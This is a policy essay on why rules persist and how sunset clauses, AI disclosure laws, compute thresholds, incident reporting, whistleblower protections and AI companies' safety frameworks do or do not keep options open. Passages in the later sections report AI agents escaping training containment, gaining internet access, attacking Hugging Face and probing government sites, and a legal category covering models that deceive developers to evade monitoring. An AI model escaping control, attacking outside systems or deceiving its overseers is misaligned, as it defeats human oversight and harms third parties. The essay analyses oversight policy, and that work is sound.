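Another explanation for persistence is lock-in, which can arise when outcomes are path dependent, meaning that they depend on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In his model, chance events early on can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best one.

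The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version in an encyclopedia article (Puffert, in *Path Dependence*). The first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10, while the first to adopt technology B would get only 4. Every ten adoptions of A add 1 to its payoff, and every ten adoptions of B would add 3 to its payoff. After 90 adoptions, A gives 19, while B would have given 31 if people had adopted it instead. But people arrive one at a time, and each sees that A is better at that moment, so nobody chooses B.

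Paul David, who developed the idea alongside Arthur, used the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typing schools first taught touch-typing on QWERTY machines, so offices bought them, which gave new typists a reason to learn on them. The width of railway track is a less disputed case. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually preferred something wider. A single railway can't easily change because its trains have to run on its neighbors' track.

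Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies the argument to government. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red balls settles at a level that depends largely on the first few draws. Pierson thinks early events are especially likely to have such lasting effects in politics because formal institutions resist change, people in power can use it to gain more, and it is often hard to tell whether a policy is working.

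The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can see a better alternative coming and act on it. A company that owned technology B could sell it at a loss to the first buyers and make its money back later. If nobody does this, switching probably costs more than it is worth, in which case staying put is not a mistake. They also showed that the famous evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies they cite put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

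Puffert replies that in most of the disputed cases nobody could foresee the payoffs, so nobody knew there was anything to fix. People who write early rules are usually in the same position. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis describe is mostly missing in politics. A company can profit from displacing a bad keyboard, but nobody owns a better law or can sell it cheaply to the first states that try it.

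Path dependence and inattention suggest different remedies. If a rule lasts because firms and voters have adapted to it, each year of delay makes change harder. Freitas-Groff found little sign of this in referendums. If a rule lasts because people forget about it, a scheduled review might be enough to make them reconsider it.

### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause puts such a date in the law itself, with mixed results. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws passed by Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired, although scholars often assume that such laws become permanent through endless renewal. Temporary laws made up 3.5% of the laws passed by the first Knesset and 15.4% of those passed by the nineteenth. But he found little connection between temporary laws and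 treating legislation as an experiment, which is the main reason scholars recommend them.

Texas uses expiry dates to make legislators reconsider its agencies. Since 1977, most state agencies have faced abolition on a set date, generally every 12 years, unless the legislature votes to keep them, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The state has carried out 603 reviews, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. It abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, about 7% of those reviewed, and moved or merged the work of 54 more.

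The reviews have probably mattered more as occasions to amend laws. Texas's alcohol laws had barely changed since 1935 when a review in 2018 and 2019 led the legislature to cut the number of license and permit types from 75 to 36. This is the commission's account of its own achievements, but inattention had prevented this kind of change for more than eighty years.

Other states were less persistent. Thirty-six passed broad sunset statutes, but by 1992 only 22 still used the process.

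In Congress, the deadline often has no consequences. Federal programs commonly have an authorization of appropriations, which sets out how much money the committees that allocate it should provide, and many of these authorizations expire. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identifies 1,447 that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year. Congress still provided $494 billion that year for activities covered by 512 of them. House and Senate rules can block such spending, but members have often waived those rules. A few years earlier, about 44% of the lapsed authorizations were more than a decade past their expiry date, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

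In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Ryan Quandt, chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank, concludes that sunsets work only when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice, which fits the contrast between Texas and Congress. His estimates of the economic effect are much harder to believe. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, one method implies that sunset reviews of agencies raised output per person by 27% to 60% over time. A review process that abolishes one agency in fourteen could hardly do that, so the estimate probably reflects other differences between states.

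The law professor Rebecca Kysar makes the strongest case against expiry dates in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). She argues that each deadline lets legislators extract favors from the interest groups that want a renewal. Lawmakers also use the dates to make tax cuts look cheap, since official estimates leave out the cost of renewing them. Congress's tax staff listed 15 expiring tax provisions in 1991 and 251 in 2010. Kysar doubts that expiry dates give lawmakers better information, partly because pressure from interest groups stops them from using what they learn.

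But her presumption against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments. Gersen (2007), whom she mostly argues against, favors temporary laws particularly for newly recognized risks. They disagree much more about taxes than about early rules.

Supporters of sunset clauses also say they help bills pass. WFD (2022), a British organization that works with parliaments, notes that parliaments often attach these clauses to controversial laws written quickly in a crisis, to reassure critics. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults. Each read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid patients. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no end date, a fixed end date, or an end date that depended on an evaluation.

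The end dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Members of Congress may behave differently from survey respondents, but a legislator should not count on a sunset clause to win over opponents, and may be giving up the law's later years without gaining support.

A law with a sunrise clause may never take effect. In 1928, Britain's Parliament passed an act to fix the date of Easter, but no government has brought it into force. Laws that expire, however, can still have lasting effects. According to the abstract of *After the sunset*, temporary laws can continue to affect people's behavior after they end, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. A temporary reporting law might therefore leave companies in the habit of reporting.

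### Testing five explanations

**Who can amend the rule.** A rule that many people must agree to change should last longer, and Section 230 and Europe's definition of a GMO both did. But the unlicensed radio rule has lasted forty years, even though three FCC commissioners could have ended it at any time. The customs moratorium ended because WTO members had to agree to renew it. A veto protects a rule that continues unless repealed, but ends one that expires unless renewed. Control over whether a rule expires by default is also a source of power. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a way for legislatures to bargain with governors over agencies.

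**A rule can last because someone benefits from keeping it.** Websites defended Section 230, internet users defended the access-charge exemption, and the FBI pressed for wider wiretapping. But the 14-day embryo limit has been British law for 36 years, though no company has made much money from it. Researchers had no reason to fight the limit until they could grow embryos that long. A rule can therefore last without beneficiaries if it has no determined opponents.

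Being able to see violations helps a rule only if someone can do something about them. Gene therapy researchers could neglect their reports because nobody was checking, and He Jiankui kept his project out of public view. Website owners can check their server logs to see which crawlers ignored robots.txt, but AI companies' crawlers ignore it anyway.

**Whether the rule produces information.** The Computer Inquiries gave the FCC evidence that it used against AT&T in other cases. The gene therapy rule was meant to produce information but produced very little. NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines largely because of a workshop and an experiment with mice, neither of which was part of the reporting the guidelines required. The radio rule gave the FCC no special information, yet it is probably the most valuable rule in the table.

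How well a definition lasts seems to depend more on where it is written than on how detailed it is. Definitions went out of date in several cases, and the European one put identical plants under different rules. But the FCC's very detailed specifications for telephone equipment aged well because engineers could revise them. The line between basic and enhanced services became much harder to change once Congress put it in a statute.

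None of the five explains both why a rule lasts and whether it gets used. A better guide to use is whether some official or company had the job or the incentive to act, as the NIH director did and telephone companies' customers did not. This explanation has a counterexample too, because the FCC had the authority to end the access-charge exemption and tried to, but public protest stopped it. A motivated official is also easier to identify afterward than in advance.

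### A biased sample

Seventeen remembered cases can disprove a claim that something always happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Historians write about Wi-Fi and Section 230 because both had large consequences. Suppose officials adopted 100 early rules, 10 of which proved useful, and historians remember eight of those 10 but only five of the other 90. Someone who studied only the remembered rules would conclude that 62% of early rules are useful. These figures are invented, but a table in which only two of seventeen rules never took hold looks like the result of similarly selective memory.

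The bias does not necessarily favor early rules. People also remember disasters, and a rule that prevented an accident leaves no accident to write about. Rules that had little effect either way are the most likely to be missing from the record.

Counting only the options that officials used causes another error, because a good option often goes unused. In the reporting law example, the feared risk had a one in ten chance of being severe. If a government passed ten such laws for unrelated risks, about nine would never be needed, even if each was a sensible bet. A historian using this method would count those nine laws as failures. The records may look the same when officials needed an option and ignored it, so the historian could also mistake a real failure for a rule that was never needed.

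Nobody knows what would have happened without these rules. Engineers might have found other frequencies for Wi-Fi a few years later, for instance. Freitas-Groff's method uses proposals that narrowly lost a vote to estimate what would have happened without a rule. It can't be applied to most of the rules in the table, because few were decided by a close public vote.

A fairer sample would start from a list made for another purpose before the results were known. In 1979, for example, Michael Marcus named several technologies besides spread spectrum that the FCC's rules were holding back, and a researcher could find out what happened to all of them. Every rule the FCC proposed between 1980 and 1985, adopted or not, would make a larger sample.

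DellaVigna and Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, assembled more than 700 state policies from seven decades to study how laws spread. A researcher could pick out the policies on new technologies and compare the states that adopted each one early with those that adopted it late or never. Researchers would have to search for failed proposals separately. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, followed towns whose voters had rejected a land preservation measure. The towns that tried again did not revise their proposals in any consistent way, but voters seemed to respond well to revisions.

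One group should assess how burdensome each rule was and who could amend it, using only documents from the time and without knowing how the rule turned out. Others could then check whether the rule was in force after five, ten and twenty years, who had changed it, and whether any later decision relied on it. They should also record whether the feared danger appeared, to distinguish options nobody needed from options officials neglected.

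Researchers studying AI rules could list every AI bill that state legislatures considered in 2025, including the ones that failed, and record what each was meant to make possible before anyone knows which of them mattered. They would then not have to reconstruct later what people had expected.

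## Do today's AI disclosure laws keep options open?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that were training very large AI models to report to the federal government. Winter and Bullock compare the resulting reporting rule to sending an email every few months. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the government has long used to collect information from industry. The duty applied above a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which Biden set at 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

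The definition was very easy for officials to change, because the order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly and the department didn't need Congress to do it. But the next president could cancel the order just as easily. The department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and then proposed its rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. There is little public evidence that anyone had acted on what companies reported.

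The federal order was revoked, but its threshold of 10^26 operations is still in use in California. State legislators put it in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53. The threshold was the part of the order most likely to go out of date, and it is now in a state statute, where it is harder to change.

### Who has to disclose what

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a short description of each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a large frontier developer, and must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk.

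Legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For example, they raised the revenue cut-off from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

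The amended RAISE Act drops the ban, adopts California's cut-offs for compute and revenue, and reduces the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has had to file anything under it yet. New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and have some power to write rules.

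The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, if a company offers them in the EU. Developers generally have to document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act has no revenue threshold for these duties.

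The EU duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can seek at most $1 million per violation.

### The threshold that models slipped under

A compute threshold is practical because developers already count operations and know roughly how many they will use before they start training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using one only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and updating it as the technology changes.

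In 2025 the usual worry was that a fixed threshold would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 would exceed 10^25. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold. The law firm Orrick also warned, in its guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that SB 53 could apply to more developers as computing improved.

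On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post mainly about another way of setting limits. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan credited fast progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more out of each operation.

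According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that Kaplan's figure covers more than pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It also includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can use a lot of computing power. If so, the figure can't be reconciled with SB 53 by assuming that Kaplan counted only pretraining.

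A commenter on the post, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and SB 53 applies to its most powerful models, but the law does not require it to publish anything about the others. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the public has lost little so far. But for models below the threshold, those reports are voluntary, and the company could stop publishing them.

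Earlier warnings had come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, not counting research and failed experiments. Outside estimates put the run at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that nearly matched the best publicly available American reasoning model on several math and coding tests.

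A cost cut-off would not have helped. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and V3 would have fallen far below both thresholds. The bill would also have exempted companies that adapted a covered model unless they spent more than $10 million. These sums would have risen with inflation while the price of computing fell, so each year a developer could have trained a larger model without reaching them. The cost cut-off was meant to spare small companies, which such cut-offs do well.

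### Who can move it

SB 1047 at least had a way to correct its threshold. It would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a board's approval. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the state's attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

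The California Department of Technology accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it can still take the disclosure into account. In August, the state's list of required reports in California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed nothing filed yet.

The statute also steers the department toward keeping some kind of compute threshold. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should aim for definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Capability tests fail the second criterion, because a company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But compute is hard for outsiders to verify. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Opus 4 models, and now thinks several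 of them used less than 10^26. Outsiders could not have enforced SB 53's threshold, because they did not know which models were above it.

The legislature can act on the recommendations or ignore them. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of legislators voted to speed it up. The FCC, by contrast, could revise its telephone specifications without a new statute.

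One argument for leaving the decision with legislators is that companies can plan around a number that changes rarely. Another is that an attorney general who could decide which companies the law covers might use that power against a company that had annoyed the governor. But raising the threshold is easier than lowering it, because few people will object to releasing companies from duties, while the companies that a lower threshold would newly cover can afford lobbyists.

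Lowering the threshold would add little burden, though. Because of the revenue cut-off, a threshold of 10^25 would still spare most start-ups the heaviest duties, and the companies it did affect already test their models. Legislators in effect chose a high threshold for a light set of duties, although covering too many models matters less when the duties are light.

Two other designs would avoid a fixed number. Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which they expected to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But one enormous training run would raise the threshold for everyone else, and regulators would have to know how large the biggest run was. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws instead cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research. Such a rule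 would cover Anthropic's efficient models as well as its largest ones, but it would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little.

The EU has more ways to correct its threshold. The Commission can change it without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. It can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it or because the Commission's panel of scientists has warned about it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless. If a model like DeepSeek's turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could deal with that model without changing the rule.

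California has no such backstop. In the opening findings of SB 53, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that more legislation might then be necessary.

### A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a new model from scratch, using 4 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. California and the EU count both stages, so the total is 6 × 10^25.

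Under California law, this is not a frontier model. If the company has never trained a model above the threshold, it isn't a frontier developer, and SB 53 requires nothing of it, however high its revenue. If it has trained one, it must publish a safety framework, but only for its models above the threshold. The state encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving the smaller model. New York's law uses the same threshold, so it will not cover the smaller model either.

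The model is six times over the EU's threshold. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it, which may be before training ends. All the duties for models with systemic risk then apply.

Now suppose the company adds 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning for version 2, bringing the total to 8.5 × 10^25, and the same again for version 3, bringing it to 1.1 × 10^26. California counts the operations used in the original training run and in all the developer's later modifications, so version 3 is a frontier model. It may differ from version 2 no more than version 2 did from version 1. SB 53 would not cover a model trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it were more capable than version 3.

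The result changes again if two companies share the work. Say the first company publishes version 1's weights and a second company adds 5 × 10^25 operations. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to reach the threshold. On a plain reading neither company qualifies, so the model has no frontier developer under California's law. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Here a third is 2 × 10^25, so the second company would take on the developer's duties.

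| Case | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The company has never trained a larger model | No duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| It has also trained a model above 10^26 | Framework for the larger model, voluntary incident reports for this one | All systemic-risk duties |
| It adds 5 × 10^25 operations of further training | All duties, once the total passes 10^26 | All systemic-risk duties |
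| Another company adds 5 × 10^25 operations | Apparently no duties for either company | Duties for both companies |

These gaps show how much of SB 53 depends on a number that federal officials picked in 2023 as a stopgap. They are not a reason to think that companies are dodging the law, because retraining a model costs far more than writing a transparency report.

### Incident reports

A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things:

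- someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and a person is killed or injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this kills or injures someone;
- outside of a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

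A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The state had clear grounds for deciding that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face did not qualify. As far as anyone knows, the agents injured nobody when they broke out of containment, and the damage was far below $1 billion. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, events that increased the risk of critical harm, so an escape could have counted even if nobody got hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake, according to Pho.

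The most serious flaw in SB 53 as a way of keeping options open is that it requires reports of a model's escape only after people are dead or injured. By then, everybody already has the evidence. Reports of escapes that did little damage would be much more useful to a legislature deciding what to do next.

Narrow reporting has an advantage, since officials might miss the important cases if companies had to report every odd thing a model did. The law also lets the public report incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review those reports. But several incidents that alarmed officials this year became public although no one was legally required to report them. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and recommends that the state expand incident reporting.

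Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, so its later request for a stronger law is a change of position. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with legislators from January to carry out the November recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

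Nobody outside the government can yet tell how much companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor its first summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, on January 1, 2027. The underlying reports are exempt from public records requests, which protects trade secrets but also prevents academics and rival companies from checking whether the state is reading them.

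California appears to have imposed no penalties under SB 53 so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The attorney general can now take such an accusation to court, whereas before 2026 it would have been about a broken promise. The law does exempt misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

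### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger that a company's report leaves out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and send them monthly updates on the investigation.

The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, by Winshell (2025), reports that the late amendments limited who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects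 people who report violations of the law and so would be little help if the danger were legal.

The compute threshold also affects which warnings SB 53 protects, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model. In the example above, a safety researcher who is worried about the company's model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations might have no protection under the law. Legislators could fix this by protecting warnings about any AI model, which would cost companies very little.

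The New York legislature passed its bill without comparable whistleblower protections. The EU's rules are broader. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former employees too. The law protects people who report violations more clearly than people who report dangers that break no law, though. The Commission's AI Office also opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

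The California attorney general will publish a first summary of whistleblower reports in January 2027. A low number could mean that employees have nothing to report, don't know about the law, or don't trust it.

### Government testing bodies

Someone in government also has to be able to check what companies disclose. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States announced its own that month. Neither began with the legal power to demand access to models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release.

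The American institute was about as vulnerable to a change of administration as the federal reporting requirement, since both came out of Biden's AI policy. But Trump's Commerce Department kept it, renaming it CAISI in June 2025 and telling it to concentrate on standards and national security. A few months later, CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models were weaker than leading American ones and easier for attackers to hijack.

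No compute threshold in an American disclosure law would have covered those models, but CAISI's staff could download and test them. Testers can move on to whatever looks dangerous this year without anyone amending a definition, which is probably why a testing body keeps more options open than a reporting duty does. The testing body also survived partly because the new administration found it useful for its own purposes.

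Today's disclosure laws are weakest on access to models. When a company does not release a model's weights, a testing body that relies on voluntary cooperation can examine only what the company chooses to show it, and may learn nothing about models the company uses internally. The EU has gone furthest in requiring access. Since August 2026 the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and evaluate it, but it has had this power for only four months.

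California has neither a testing body like Britain's nor the EU's power of access, and it plans to rely partly on private verifiers. A recent law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and Newsom has ordered agencies to put it into effect quickly. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised on the November recommendations, has advocated a similar scheme of private regulators.

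Few people could supervise the verifiers. Ziosi and colleagues argue that early decisions, such as how officials sort incident reports, will shape for years how California manages AI risks. One co-author of their report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has gone to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the Ziosi report, is now at OpenAI.

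## Are AI developers' voluntary commitments lasting?

The safety frameworks that SB 53 now requires began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the containment levels for biology laboratories, and required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's most demanding promise, "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

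OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including these three, promised governments that they would publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

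All three companies still have a framework, but its contents have changed a good deal.

### What the companies changed

| Revision | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Named the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three | Rushed tests were worse tests |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programs; two separate thresholds for automated AI research | Nothing major | To clarify which capabilities need more safeguards |
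| Anthropic, May 2025 | Nothing major | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Called the revision minor |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public safety goals and regular risk reports | The commitment to pause | Competition and weak regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Security recommendations; a plan for deceptive models | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Some safeguards do little good unless everyone uses them |
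| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews before some large internal uses | Nothing major | Lessons from earlier versions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New research on risks such as models undermining safeguards | Persuasion as a tracked risk; requirements may change if a rival releases a dangerous model | Other policies cover persuasion better |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Offline training and a fast shutdown system | Nothing major | Models had escaped containment |

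Most of these changes were additions, and some of the loosening was sensible. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, where it admitted four cases in the first year in which it had not fully followed the policy. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best. The company judged that none of these failures had created much risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

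The timing of two other changes is harder to defend. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The if-then commitment took effect and imposed costs on the company, but only after Anthropic had narrowed it.

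On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set out the safeguards each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing development without them. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years.

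Anthropic could always amend its policy, which since 2024 had allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already crossed a dangerous threshold without protection. But the original promise to pause seemed unconditional and had helped build the company's reputation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

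Google and OpenAI had put similar conditions in their frameworks a year earlier, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A fair argument for such conditions is that one company's restraint makes little difference if a rival's unprotected model already endangers everyone. OpenAI also added safeguards, including a promise to say publicly when it used the exception. But if every framework allows a company to loosen its rules because another has, one careless developer can free all the others to loosen theirs. The promise the companies made in Seoul had no exception for competition.

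The new Anthropic policy has had some success on its own terms. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that matched the efforts of hundreds of outside participants. It finished the work in October. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports. These additions are useful, but a company that sets its own goals and decides when it has met them is much less constrained than one that has agreed to stop. As of December 2, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current policy.

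### Pauses that nobody had promised

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a pause in some reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On September 20 a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to an Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

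OpenAI then rewrote its pre-release rules, which had been the weakest part of its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working toward full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

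OpenAI's November rules cover research, staff use and public release separately, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Models now train without internet access, the system stops a job automatically if monitoring detects a connection, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. That last measure preserves the option to stop a model, but OpenAI built it only after it had needed to stop one and the existing switch had not worked.

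Anthropic also paused, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. On November 30 it announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei, still thinks that stopping AI *development* is neither feasible nor desirable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that companies and governments slow it down instead.

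These pauses suggest that AI companies will sometimes give something up for safety. But the pauses were short or limited, and they came after visible accidents, whereas the biologists of 1974 stopped before anyone had been hurt. OpenAI decided on its own when its safeguards were good enough to resume. A promise made in advance is supposed to give people who lose money each day they wait less control over that decision.

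### Scoring the companies

In the 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the Biden administration. They turned the promises into detailed criteria and checked each company's public record against them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

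A company that guarded its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero, so those zeros do not prove that 11 companies had poor security. Still, outsiders have little reason to rely on a voluntary commitment they cannot check.

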